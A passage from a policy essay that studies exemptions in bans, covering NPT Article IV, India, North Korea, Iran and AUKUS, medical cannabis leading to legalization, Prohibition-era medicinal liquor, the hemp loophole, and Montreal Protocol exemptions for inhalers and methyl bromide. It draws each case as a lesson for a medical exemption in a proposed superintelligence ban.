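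But Article IV did not win over India, which wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, or Brazil, which called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty. Mexico had already renounced nuclear weapons in a Latin American treaty and would probably have joined anyway. Wilson Center's *Memorandum for Presidential Approval* (1968) shows that Mexico's president wanted changes that would win more support from other countries. The concession could change the outcome only for countries that were undecided because of concerns about peaceful nuclear use, just as a medical exemption could sway only those undecided because of concerns about medical use.

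West Germany and Japan already had advanced industries and mainly wanted nobody to obstruct them. A clear limit on the treaty's scope and fair inspections might have satisfied them without a right to other countries' technology, which mattered more to developing countries.

### Why fuel plants can also make bombs

About seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges to separate out the heavier atoms. Most power reactors use fuel with about 4% uranium-235, while a bomb typically uses about 90%.

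Those percentages make fuel look much further from a bomb than it is. To reach 4%, a plant has to remove about 825 of the 993 heavier atoms. Removing another 167 or so brings the uranium to 90%.

Engineers measure the effort by giving each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on *x*, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Multiplying the value per kilogram by the weight gives the value of a whole batch. The work needed is the combined value of the product and the waste, minus the value of the uranium that went in. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, making one kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units of work. Making the 27 kilograms of 4% fuel needed as a starting point already takes 143 of those units.

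| Enrichment | Example | Share of the work to 90% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | A ceiling that Iran rejected in December 2026 | 69% |
| 4% | Fuel for power reactors | 74% |
| 20% | Fuel for some research reactors | 92% |
| 60% | Iran's highest declared production level | 98% |

A country can also build a bomb with plutonium. Reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates out the plutonium, which can then go into new fuel or a bomb. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, points out that neither enrichment nor reprocessing makes much economic sense for a country with only a few reactors. Such a country is therefore likely to attract suspicion if it wants either, even though the same plant would be ordinary in a larger program.

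### How inspectors look for diversion

IAEA inspectors work rather like auditors. Plant operators report how much nuclear material they hold, and inspectors check the records, take measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect movements that nobody reported. They also calculate the material unaccounted for:

(opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero, but no measurement is perfect. Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%. Their margin of error is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. Seals and cameras help make up for this. Accounting works much better at an ordinary power reactor, where inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies.

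Detecting a diversion doesn't stop it, and a country can leave the treaty before diverting anything. Article X allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) includes a 1968 warning from a State Department analyst that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", withdraw and quickly build a weapon.

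### India's "peaceful" explosion

India never joined the NPT. Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for the reactor, both in return for promises of peaceful use. India separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in a 1974 underground test, which the government called a peaceful nuclear explosion. Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, acknowledged in 1997 that the device was a bomb.

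India's nuclear test shows that a promise about purpose gives little assurance when nobody can inspect the reactor or agree on what "peaceful" means. India was outside the treaty, so its test doesn't show that Article IV failed.

Timerbaev reports that India and Brazil wanted the treaty to let countries without nuclear weapons build nuclear explosives for peaceful projects. The drafters instead banned those countries from having any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. Article V offered them the benefits of peaceful explosions while the nuclear powers kept control of the devices. Nobody therefore has to judge what an explosion is for, and a country can't escape the ban by calling a bomb peaceful.

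### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992, long after its 18-month deadline. By then it had secretly built a reactor suited to making plutonium. The IAEA concluded that the country had probably produced enough for one or two bombs.

North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, then suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. When it left in January 2003, it claimed it owed only the remaining day's notice. It tested a bomb in 2006.

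North Korea made little use of civilian energy as cover for its weapons program, though critics of the treaty sometimes cite it as a country that did. Miller notes that satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines connected to its reactors, and it had no working nuclear power program as late as 2017. The late inspections and the withdrawal clause helped it more than Article IV did.

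### Iran's claim to enrichment

Iran has relied on Article IV openly and for much longer. It has been a party to the treaty since 1970, and in 2002 an opposition group revealed an enrichment site that Iran had not declared. The UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran later began enriching to 60%. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

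Article IV mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. Iran argues that its right to peaceful nuclear energy includes both, and its argument has some historical support. Burr reports that the US government publicly treated even reprocessing as compatible with peaceful use, provided that inspectors could monitor it. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, a statement to a treaty conference, instead stresses that members have this right only if they comply with Articles I and II, so a country seeking a bomb would lose its claim.

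These readings are compatible in principle, but they leave open who decides whether Iran is seeking a bomb, and on what evidence. Burr concludes that politics has partly determined which nuclear activities each country can carry out. The United States confirmed Japan's right to reprocess plutonium in a 1988 agreement, while the 2015 agreement restricted Iran's enrichment without denying that it had a right to enrich.

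The argument continued through another war, which began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026. After a ceasefire in April, Iran wanted the final settlement to include its right to enrich, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the initial memorandum in June called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. Iran has refused to send that uranium to another country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

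In December, Iran's mission in Vienna declared that neither the NPT nor any other binding instrument set a 3% ceiling on enrichment, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. The mission is correct about the NPT, which sets no percentage limit. However, earlier Security Council resolutions demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether. Britain, France and Germany used a procedure to restore those resolutions in September 2025, but Iran, Russia and China consider the restoration invalid.

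### Nuclear fuel for submarines

The treaty bans nuclear explosives, not every military use of nuclear energy. Timerbaev recalls American negotiators telling the Soviets that supplying fuel for a submarine's reactor would be legal because the reactor was not a weapon. Paragraph 14 of the model inspection agreement, which governments completed in 1971, lets a country withdraw nuclear material from normal safeguards while using it for a military purpose that the treaty allows. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

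No country without nuclear weapons has operated a nuclear submarine of its own under this provision. Australia plans to be the first, under the AUKUS partnership it announced with Britain and the United States in 2021. It intends to buy American submarines from the early 2030s and later build others to a joint design. The reactors in both types use weapon-grade uranium, probably several hundred kilograms in each submarine. The IAEA assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium could be enough for a bomb.

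Australia says it will receive the reactors as sealed units that need no refuelling, and has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. It is negotiating special arrangements with the IAEA so that inspectors can confirm that no material is missing. China objects that the plan would spread bomb material to a country without nuclear weapons. Australia looks unlikely to divert the fuel, although its prime minister at the time the treaty was new opposed giving up the nuclear option. The greater concern is that a less trusted government could ask for the same treatment, and Brazil is already developing a nuclear submarine.

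The provision has gone unused for more than fifty years because few countries needed it. Its long stability is therefore weak evidence of how it will work once several navies depend on it.

### Whether civilian programs lead to weapons

To test whether civilian nuclear activity makes weapons more likely, Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they also faced security threats. Even research reactors and training for scientists raised the likelihood.

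Miller studied nuclear power programs instead. His data has one entry for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, and he calculated how often a country started a weapons program in the following year:

| Status in a given year | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons program |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
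| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |

The lower half of the table seems to support Fuhrmann, although 0.51% of 780 is only four cases, compared with about eleven in the last row. When Miller left out Iran, whose power program was dormant when the country began seeking weapons, the apparent effect in his simplest model shrank and was no longer near statistical significance.

Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes weapons easier to build. Miller ran nine models, most of them adjusting for such differences, and found no effect of reactors on starting a weapons program that was statistically significant at the 95% level. In one model that adjusted for wealth and industry, a reactor operating or under construction multiplied the odds of starting a program by 1.4, while industrial capacity multiplied them by 7.24. Weapons programs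 are so rare that these tests could easily miss a moderate effect, as Miller acknowledges.

He also looked at which weapons programs succeeded. Four of the nine countries with an energy program got nuclear weapons, compared with three of the eight without one. If North Korea counts as having an energy program, because foreign companies briefly worked on power reactors there, the figures become five of ten and two of seven. The sample is so small that reclassifying one country noticeably changes the comparison.

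Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, since they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller's measure leaves out research reactors, such as the one that produced the plutonium for India's first bomb. Some governments may also have sought civilian help because they already wanted weapons, in which case the agreements would be partly a result of that ambition.

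Miller's explanation is more useful for AI policy than his exact figures. A civilian program gives foreign intelligence agencies reactors, scientists and purchases to watch, and it gives suppliers something to cut off if the country misbehaves. In the 1970s, the United States at least partly succeeded in blocking sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or in adding safeguards to those sales. Iraq, by contrast, came within a few years of a basic weapons capability in the 1980s through a largely hidden program without power reactors.

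A medical exemption from a superintelligence ban might similarly lead laboratories to work openly and give them permits they would not want to lose. But Miller attributes the nuclear result largely to governments that worked to prevent diversion, so an exemption alone would not produce the same effect. He warns in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that the United States is losing its leverage to do this as Russia and others take over the reactor market.

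### How governments narrowed the right in practice

No one has ever amended the NPT. Suppliers, inspectors and changing technology have nevertheless narrowed what members can do with Article IV.

India's 1974 nuclear test alarmed the countries that exported nuclear equipment, and they met in London from 1975 to agree on common rules. The treaty already required inspections of whatever they exported, but a buyer outside the treaty could keep its other nuclear sites closed to inspectors. In 1978 the United States began to require inspections of all a buyer's nuclear sites, and the exporters, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, adopted the same condition in 1992. Because the group works by agreement among governments, it can also relax its rules, and in 2008 it exempted India from the 1992 condition.

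Iraq's secret program exposed a different weakness: inspectors mostly checked sites that governments had declared. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to other locations at short notice. Most NPT members have accepted it, but it is voluntary. Iran applied it for several years and stopped in 2021.

Article V fell out of use for another reason. The Soviet Union carried out 124 explosions for civilian purposes before ending its program in 1988, and the United States ended its own in 1973. Both programs had problems with radioactive contamination, and the American one also failed to show an economic benefit. Timerbaev writes that no country ever officially requested an explosion under the treaty. Campaigners can't expect a right to medical AI to fall out of use in the same way, because patients would probably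 keep finding uses for it.

### Why a right is harder to withdraw

Removing enrichment from Article IV would require approval from a majority of all NPT members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's 35-seat board. Any one of those states could block the change. The amendment would take effect only after a majority had ratified it, and it would not bind a country that refused to ratify. In the earlier model of how exemptions accumulate, a right this well protected has a removal rate close to zero.

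An applicant for an exemption has to show that its project qualifies, but if it has a right, the authority also has to justify interfering. A country that loses the argument can then accuse the others of breaking the bargain and threaten to leave the treaty. Export controls avoid part of this problem because Article IV doesn't entitle a buyer to any particular machine, but developing countries have long argued that such controls violate its promise of "the fullest possible exchange".

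The MIRI draft treaty on superintelligence does not create a comparable right to medical AI, because its authorities can refuse a medical exemption. Governments without leading AI laboratories might still demand such a right as a condition of joining, as Mexico did with nuclear energy on behalf of countries without nuclear weapons.

A right to train large medical models would be riskier than the right in Article IV. A country with reactor fuel still has to enrich it further and build a weapon, which gives inspectors a chance to notice, whereas a large training run could produce the banned system directly. Negotiators could instead offer a right to use approved medical models that someone else had trained under supervision. Article V took a similar approach by promising every member the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions while leaving the devices with the nuclear powers.

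## Medical cannabis and the road to general legalization

California allowed medical cannabis in 1996, and 24 American states now let adults use cannabis for any reason. Critics of medical exemptions can cite this history to support the wedge claim that a medical exemption made general legalization more likely. The order of events can't prove the claim, because a state willing to allow recreational cannabis would nearly always have been willing to allow medical cannabis sooner. Testing the claim would require estimating how likely the same state would have been to legalize recreational use if it had never passed a medical law.

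A milder claim is that the medical exemption only made legalization happen sooner. That would still matter for a superintelligence ban, because many of its supporters want time for safety research. If an exemption ended the ban ten years early, they would lose those ten years even if the ban was never going to last.

### From one medical state to 24 recreational ones

California's Proposition 215 passed with about 56% of the vote. It protected patients whose doctors recommended cannabis for cancer, AIDS, chronic pain and several other conditions, or for "any other illness for which marijuana provides relief". In 2012 voters in Colorado and Washington approved the first laws allowing recreational use.

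| End of year | States with medical laws | States with recreational laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1 | 0 |
| 2000 | 8 | 0 |
| 2012 | 18 | 2 |
| 2016 | 28 | 8 |
| 2026 | 41 | 24 |

The 2026 figures come from the Marijuana Policy Project, a campaign group that includes Georgia in its count, which passed a full medical law this year. *Medical Marijuana State-by-State Overview* (2026), from the Federation of State Medical Boards, lists 39 medical cannabis states. The totals differ mainly because some states allow only weak products or cover only a few conditions.

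All 24 states that legalized recreational cannabis had a medical law first. The median gap was about eleven years, ranging from one year in Virginia to twenty in California. This pattern fits the wedge claim, but it also fits a steady rise in public support, with medical laws passing first because they needed less support, not because they led to recreational laws.

### What campaigners said about their strategy

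Opponents of medical cannabis often quote Keith Stroup, the founder of the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML). In a February 1979 interview with the *Emory Wheel*, a student newspaper in Atlanta, he predicted that many states would soon allow cannabis for chemotherapy patients and said NORML would be using the issue "as a red herring to give marijuana a good name". The quotation usually appears without the part about chemotherapy.

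In Stroup's defence, NORML had never hidden that it wanted cannabis to be legal for all adults. Its interest in patients also predated the remark, since it had petitioned the federal government in 1972 to let doctors prescribe the drug. Stroup could have believed that patients deserved the medicine and also expected their example to change minds.

Richard Cowan, who led NORML in the early 1990s, was just as open in 1993, when he called medical cannabis the movement's "strongest suit" and its point of leverage. Other campaigners had different aims. Dennis Peron, who helped write Proposition 215, had lost his partner to AIDS and ran a club that supplied cannabis to patients. In 2016 he opposed the measure that legalized recreational cannabis in California.

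These statements are evidence of what some campaigners intended, but the laws Stroup had in mind did little for his wider cause. More than 30 states had passed them by the mid-1980s, and most of these laws set up research programs that supplied few patients. Support for legalization in Gallup's polls fell from 28% in 1977 to 23% in 1985.

### Four ways an exemption could lead to legalization

Drug policy researchers Beau Kilmer and Robert MacCoun argued in a 2017 review that medical cannabis laws smoothed the transition to general legalization. This could have happened in four main ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

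People may stop fearing cannabis as they become familiar with patients and licensed shops and see no obvious harm. Shereen Khatapoush and Denise Hallfors compared surveys of people aged 16 to 25 in California and other states from 1995 to 1999. Some attitudes to cannabis changed after Proposition 215, but use did not increase. A 2018 analysis of 11 studies by Aaron Sarvet and colleagues also found no rise in teenage use after medical cannabis laws passed.

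Voters who worried less about cannabis because a feared harm didn't appear were responding to evidence about the danger. Exempt AI projects could also make the public less worried, but with less justification. Teenage cannabis use changes gradually and surveys can track it, but ten harmless medical models would be weak evidence about an eleventh that was far more capable.

Legalizing medical cannabis creates companies that would earn more if recreational sales were also legal. Richard Lee, who ran medical cannabis businesses in Oakland, spent more than $1 million on a 2010 measure to legalize recreational use in California. In Florida, the medical cannabis company Trulieve gave more than $140 million to a similar campaign in 2024. Both measures failed, although Florida's won 56% of the vote, short of the 60% the state requires.

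Some of the medical cannabis industry fought legalization. Lee's measure lost in Humboldt, Mendocino and Trinity, the counties best known for growing cannabis, where many growers feared lower prices and larger competitors. In Washington, medical dispensary owners were among the loudest opponents of the 2012 measure. Rich donors such as the insurance executive Peter Lewis paid for much of the early campaigning, so industry money can't explain the first victories. Industry money mattered more in later campaigns, such as Missouri's successful one in 2022, which medical companies largely funded. The new law let those companies sell to recreational customers before other businesses could.

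If qualifying conditions are so loose that almost anyone can get a doctor's recommendation, a medical law is already close to general legalization. Arthur Robin Williams and colleagues found in 2016 that the older, less regulated medical programs had far higher enrolment than newer ones and accounted for nearly all the country's patients. High enrolment doesn't prove abuse, however. Kevin Boehnke and colleagues reported in 2019, from state registries, that chronic pain made up about 65% of patients' qualifying conditions. They judged that about 85% of all the reported conditions had substantial or conclusive evidence that cannabis helps.

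States don't seem to have needed loose medical cannabis rules to legalize recreational use later. The nine states that passed medical laws before 2005 and went on to legalize recreational use took an average of about 16 years to do so. The twelve that passed medical laws in 2010 or later, many of them with tighter rules, took about seven. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it leaves out states with recent medical laws that may still legalize recreational use many years from now. But New York and Minnesota both began with strict medical programs that banned smoking cannabis, and both legalized recreational use within nine years.

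A state that licenses medical cannabis already has inspectors, tracking systems and shops that it can use for recreational sales. Colorado and Washington legalized recreational cannabis on the same day in 2012. Colorado had regulated its medical businesses closely and at first gave recreational licences only to them. Its recreational shops opened after 14 months. Washington, which had no comparable licensing system for medical sales, took 20 months. Two states are a small sample, and this comparison only covers how quickly legalization took effect, not whether voters would approve it. But a legislator may find it easier to support a change when a working system already exists.

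An office that licensed medical AI projects would create the same kind of precedent. Its staff would know how to inspect large training runs, which would help them enforce a ban but also make it easier to permit runs for other purposes.

### The rise in support across the country

The rival explanation is that Americans changed their minds about cannabis for other reasons, and that this change led to both medical and recreational laws. Gallup found 25% support for legalization in 1995, 50% in 2011, 70% in 2023 and 64% in 2025. The General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, shows support rising from about 16% in 1990 to about a quarter in 1996, so the rise began before California's 1996 medical cannabis law.

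Support also grew in states that had hardly any medical access. In 2018, Texas allowed only some epilepsy patients to use cannabis, and only products low in THC, its main intoxicating substance. In a poll that year by the University of Texas and the *Texas Tribune*, 53% wanted possession of at least small amounts to be legal for any purpose. Support for same-sex marriage grew even faster in these decades without any medical exemption, which suggests that attitudes on social questions can shift this much by themselves. Uruguay legalized recreational cannabis in 2013 without an earlier medical program.

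Jacob Felson, Amy Adamczyk and Christopher Thomas (2019) combined the General Social Survey with a national survey of drug use and word searches of the *New York Times* to study why support for legalization had risen. It had risen among nearly all groups, whatever their politics, religion or education. They found that legalization in one state had not changed attitudes in neighbouring states, and that changes in cannabis use explained little of the shift. They attributed it partly to declining religious affiliation, less punitive attitudes to crime and a change in how the media framed the drug.

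Part of that change in framing was a growing emphasis on medicine, so the study leaves room for a national version of the wedge. A Texan could read about cancer patients in California and become more sympathetic to legalization without living near a dispensary. This complicates the most obvious test, which compares how opinion changed in two sets of states:

Estimated effect = change in states that passed medical laws − change in states that did not

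Suppose support rose from 35% to 55% in the first group and from 27% to 45% in the second. The estimated effect is 20 − 18 = 2 points, which makes the medical laws look unimportant. But if news about patients had raised support by 10 points in every state, the true effect in the first group would be 12 points, because the comparison leaves out any effect the two groups share.

Close votes offer a cleaner test, because states where a medical measure barely passed should resemble states where one barely failed. South Dakota rejected medical cannabis in 2006 with 48% in favour, Arkansas rejected it in 2012 with 49%, and Florida's 2014 measure won 58% when it needed 60%. All three states have since passed medical laws, and none has a recreational law in force. That would fit the wedge claim if most states that narrowly approved medical cannabis in the same years had since legalized recreational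 use, but there are too few close votes to say much. Researchers would also need to know whether the existence of a medical industry changed what legislators or donors did, since an exemption could lead to wider legalization that way without changing public opinion.

The medical laws probably brought legalization forward in some states, mainly by giving later campaigns money and a licensing system. The evidence that the laws changed voters' minds is weaker, and many of the same states might have legalized anyway as support rose nationally.

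### States that stopped at medical use

The Marijuana Policy Project counts 17 states that allow medical cannabis but not recreational sales or use. Hawaii has had its medical law since 2000, so an exemption can last at least 25 years without leading to general legalization. *7 states that could still legalize cannabis in 2026* (Lange, 2026) listed Hawaii, Florida and New Hampshire among the states where this year's efforts had already ended. Louisiana considered letting a few medical outlets sell to all adults, but according to the Los Angeles Department of Cannabis Regulation, the plan failed when the legislative session ended in June.

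Oklahoma is the hardest case for the wedge claim. Its 2018 medical law was loose, with no list of qualifying conditions, and at the program's peak nearly one resident in ten had a patient card. The state had a cannabis industry and a public familiar with the drug, yet about 62% of voters rejected recreational cannabis in March 2023. Some may have disliked the number of shops and illegal farms. Others had little reason to vote for legalization because they could already buy cannabis with a card. An exemption can therefore weaken the demand for repealing a ban, though Oklahoma's was so loose that it left little of the ban to repeal.

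States that have legalized recreational cannabis have so far kept it legal. In November 2026 Massachusetts held the first statewide vote on repealing recreational legalization, and 75.6% voted against repeal, according to NORML's *Massachusetts Overwhelmingly Rejects Marijuana Legalization Repeal Measure* (2026). NORML campaigned against the measure, but the margin leaves little doubt about opinion in the state.

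### Federal law catches up with the states

Federal law has slowly followed the states that legalized medical cannabis. Congress put cannabis in Schedule I, the strictest category of controlled drugs, in 1970. Since the 2015 budget, it has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical cannabis laws. On 23 April 2026, the department moved FDA-approved cannabis drugs and cannabis covered by a state medical licence to the less strict Schedule III.

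The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains that licensed medical businesses can now register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and deduct ordinary expenses from their federal taxes. A tax rule for sellers of Schedule I and II drugs previously denied them those deductions. The Justice Department's order builds the states' licensing systems into the federal one, so the federal government now benefits from the administrative model that helped Colorado.

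The department relied on the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs to skip the usual rulemaking. The treaty is itself a ban with a medical and scientific exemption, since it requires governments to limit cannabis to those purposes. It also requires them to make prescriptions mandatory and to buy the entire harvest. The department interpreted the exemption generously, though its wording hasn't changed. The American order accepts a doctor's certificate instead of a prescription. To meet the purchase requirement, it provides for the government to buy the crop at a nominal price and sell it back.

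Recreational cannabis is illegal under federal law and would remain so even if the government moved all cannabis to Schedule III. A hearing on that wider move was due to begin in June. NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) reports that in October the judge refused to hear more testimony but allowed extra briefs. Angell (2026), in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, reported on 6 November that both sides had filed the briefs and were waiting for the judge's decision.

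### Medicinal liquor under Prohibition

Alcohol Prohibition had a medical exemption from the start. The Eighteenth Amendment, in force from January 1920, banned intoxicating liquor only "for beverage purposes". The Volstead Act, which enforced it, let licensed doctors prescribe alcohol. They could prescribe a patient no more than a pint of spirits every ten days, and pharmacists could not refill the prescription.

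In March 1921 the outgoing attorney general ruled that doctors could also prescribe beer. Brewers were delighted, but that November Congress banned prescriptions for beer and limited each doctor to 100 liquor prescriptions every 90 days. The Supreme Court upheld the ban on medicinal beer in 1924 and the limits on other liquor in 1926, the second time by five votes to four.

Many doctors and pharmacists abused the exemption. Patients typically paid about $3 for a prescription and about as much again to fill it, and doctors had little reason to examine them closely. The bootlegger George Remus bought distilleries and drug companies to withdraw whiskey legally as medicine, then diverted it to illegal buyers. Yet some doctors believed in the treatment. In a 1922 poll by the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, 51% of respondents considered whiskey a necessary medicine, although the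 association had rejected the therapeutic use of alcohol five years earlier.

The caps kept legal prescriptions small compared with the old market. Doctors are commonly estimated to have written about 11 million a year. At a pint each, that is about 1.4 million gallons, or around 1% of the spirits Americans drank annually before the war. Diverted medicinal whiskey added to this, but smugglers and illegal stills supplied far more than pharmacies did.

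The exemption for medicinal alcohol probably contributed little to repeal in 1933. The Depression made the government want alcohol taxes and jobs, and many voters blamed Prohibition for organized crime. Wealthy opponents such as the du Pont family paid for much of the repeal campaign. Medicinal sales did keep a few distillers in business, and the sight of healthy people collecting whiskey from a pharmacy probably reduced respect for the law. But Congress lifted the limits on prescriptions only in March 1933, after it had sent repeal to the states.

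Supporters of Prohibition wrote the exemption for medicinal liquor and tightened it when it grew. Most of the early medical cannabis laws, including Proposition 215, were written by opponents of the cannabis ban, who did not want to keep them narrow. A medical exemption drafted by campaigners for a superintelligence ban would be more like the liquor exemption, at least until others gained the power to amend it.

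### How a definition of hemp legalized intoxicating drinks

Hemp is cannabis grown for fibre, seeds and other products that don't intoxicate. In the 2018 Farm Bill, Congress removed it from the definition of marijuana so that farmers could grow it freely. The change limited the scope of the ban and had no medical purpose, but within a few years it opened a national market in intoxicating products, while recreational cannabis was still illegal in most states.

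The problem was that Congress defined hemp by concentration, as cannabis with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC (the best-known form of THC) by dry weight. That concentration is low for a plant but can add up to a large dose in food. A 4-gram gummy could contain 12 milligrams, while many recreational users take 5 or 10 milligrams at a time. The limit also did not cover other intoxicating forms of THC, which manufacturers could make from legal hemp extracts. The DEA argued that some of these synthetic products fell outside the Farm Bill, but several federal courts disagreed.

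| | 2018 definition | Definition passed in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the 0.3% limit counts | Delta-9 THC | Total THC, including the acid that becomes THC when heated |
| Limit for a finished product | None beyond the 0.3% | 0.4 milligrams of THC per container |
| Compounds the cannabis plant can't make | Not excluded | Excluded |

A ban that measured only training compute could fail in a similar way as algorithms improved.

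Congress passed the new definition as part of a government funding bill and gave businesses a year to adjust, which they used to lobby. Hasse reports in *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban* (2026) that President Trump signed a law on 2 September postponing most of the restrictions to 11 December. According to NORML's *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect* (2026), only the ban on products containing compounds that cannabis can't produce naturally, such as THC-O, took effect on the original date of 12 November. Ordinary hemp drinks and gummies stayed legal for another month.

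Five days later Senators Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Hemp Guardrails Act, which would replace the wider ban with a minimum age of 21 and FDA oversight. MPR News' *U.S. Sens. Amy Klobuchar, Tim Sheehy introduce bill* (2026) quotes the lobbyist for Minnesota's craft brewers, who said he had worked closely with the senators on the bill. Brewers had started making THC drinks because of the loophole, so the 2018 definition created one of the groups now defending it. The Veterans of Foreign Wars also asked Congress to stop the ban. So far the dispute fits Tullock's argument that people who have built businesses on a privilege will fight to keep it.

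The administration wanted Congress to protect certain hemp products, while 14 Republican senators urged Trump to let the ban go ahead (Angell, 2026, *White House Asks Congress To Keep Hemp Products Legal*). By 4 December, as time ran out to include their bill in the next funding law, the sponsors had substantially rewritten it (Angell, 2026, *Bipartisan Senators Revise Hemp Bill With New Regulations*). Eight years after the Farm Bill, Congress has closed the loophole for synthetic compounds and has until 11 December to decide about the rest.

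## When exemptions shrink

Some exemptions have shrunk to nothing, although critics expect them to widen. Several were in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its member governments exempted different uses in different ways, which allows a comparison of designs within a single treaty. The exemptions for asthma inhalers and for fumigating farm soil both ended. A third exemption, for fumigating traded goods, still permits about 8,000 tonnes a year of the chemical that farmers had to give up.

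### Asthma inhalers

A metered-dose inhaler uses a propellant to push a measured puff of medicine into the lungs. For decades the propellant was a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), one of the main chemicals the treaty bans. Developed countries stopped making CFCs for most purposes in 1996. *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016), a bulletin from the UN technology centre APCTT, reports that patients who relied on inhalers had no CFC-free replacements at the time. The European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998) put world use at about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, for around 500 million inhalers.

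Governments had prepared for this in 1992. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use counts as essential only if it meets two criteria:

- It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society.
- No alternative is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

Even for an essential use, a country could make new CFCs only if it had taken every economically feasible step to reduce the amount needed and existing or recycled stocks were not enough.

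Governments had to nominate their essential uses at least nine months before a treaty meeting. The treaty's expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), then recommended how much to allow and for how long. It also had to identify earlier uses that no longer qualified. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the process more than a year ahead and divided the approved amount among individual companies, according to its *Essential Uses of CFCs for Metered-Dose Inhalers*.

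The rules became stricter as new inhalers arrived. In 2000 governments agreed that a newly approved CFC inhaler would not count as essential unless it met the criteria on its own. A later decision, quoted by the Ozone Secretariat, set a deadline for developed countries to submit a plan for phasing out CFC inhalers whose only active ingredient was salbutamol, the most common asthma drug. A country that missed the deadline would get no more CFCs for essential uses.

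The companies that made inhalers also developed the substitutes. edie's *Commission proposes strategy to phase out CFC inhalers* names 3M, Glaxo Wellcome and Boehringer Ingelheim. They held patents on the new inhalers, while cheap generic salbutamol inhalers still used CFCs, so ending the exemption would remove their competitors.

Patients were more divided. When the FDA outlined a phase-out in 1997, it received nearly 10,000 comments, many from patients afraid of losing their medicine. In response, the FDA said it would remove a drug from the essential list only if a CFC-free product contained the same active ingredient, was about as convenient, was in adequate supply, and had evidence from ordinary use. In 2003 a coalition of patient and medical groups asked the FDA to end the exemption for salbutamol, which it did at the end of 2008.

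The change raised patients' costs. Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2015 that the average out-of-pocket cost of a salbutamol prescription for privately insured Americans rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban. The manufacturers' interest in higher prices helped shrink the exemption, so concentrated benefits can work against an exemption as well as for it.

The substitutes didn't have to satisfy every user. When the FDA proposed to drop nasal steroid sprays from its list, some people objected to the taste and smell of the water-based versions. The FDA pointed out that the treaty's members had not approved any CFCs for these sprays since the general ban.

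Inhaler makers used about 300 tonnes of CFCs in 2013, down from about 10,000 in 1997, according to an industry notice, *Succes for the replacement of CFCs by HFCs in pharmaceutical aerosols* (2015). The notice gives 2015 as the last year of exemptions. The phase-out took two decades, and the new propellants also need replacing because they are strong greenhouse gases. TEAP (2026) reports that the first inhaler with a less harmful propellant is now on sale in Britain.

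### Methyl bromide on farms and in ports

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that kills insects, fungi and weeds. Farmers injected it into soil before planting crops such as strawberries, and exporters used it on grain, fruit and timber. It also destroys ozone, so governments added it to the treaty in 1992 and later agreed to end its use by 2005 in developed countries and by 2015 in developing ones.

To get a critical-use exemption after the deadline, a government had to show that losing methyl bromide would cause significant market disruption, that no feasible alternative existed for the crop and place, and that it was working to develop one. TEAP reviewed each request, and the member governments approved a number of tonnes for one year.

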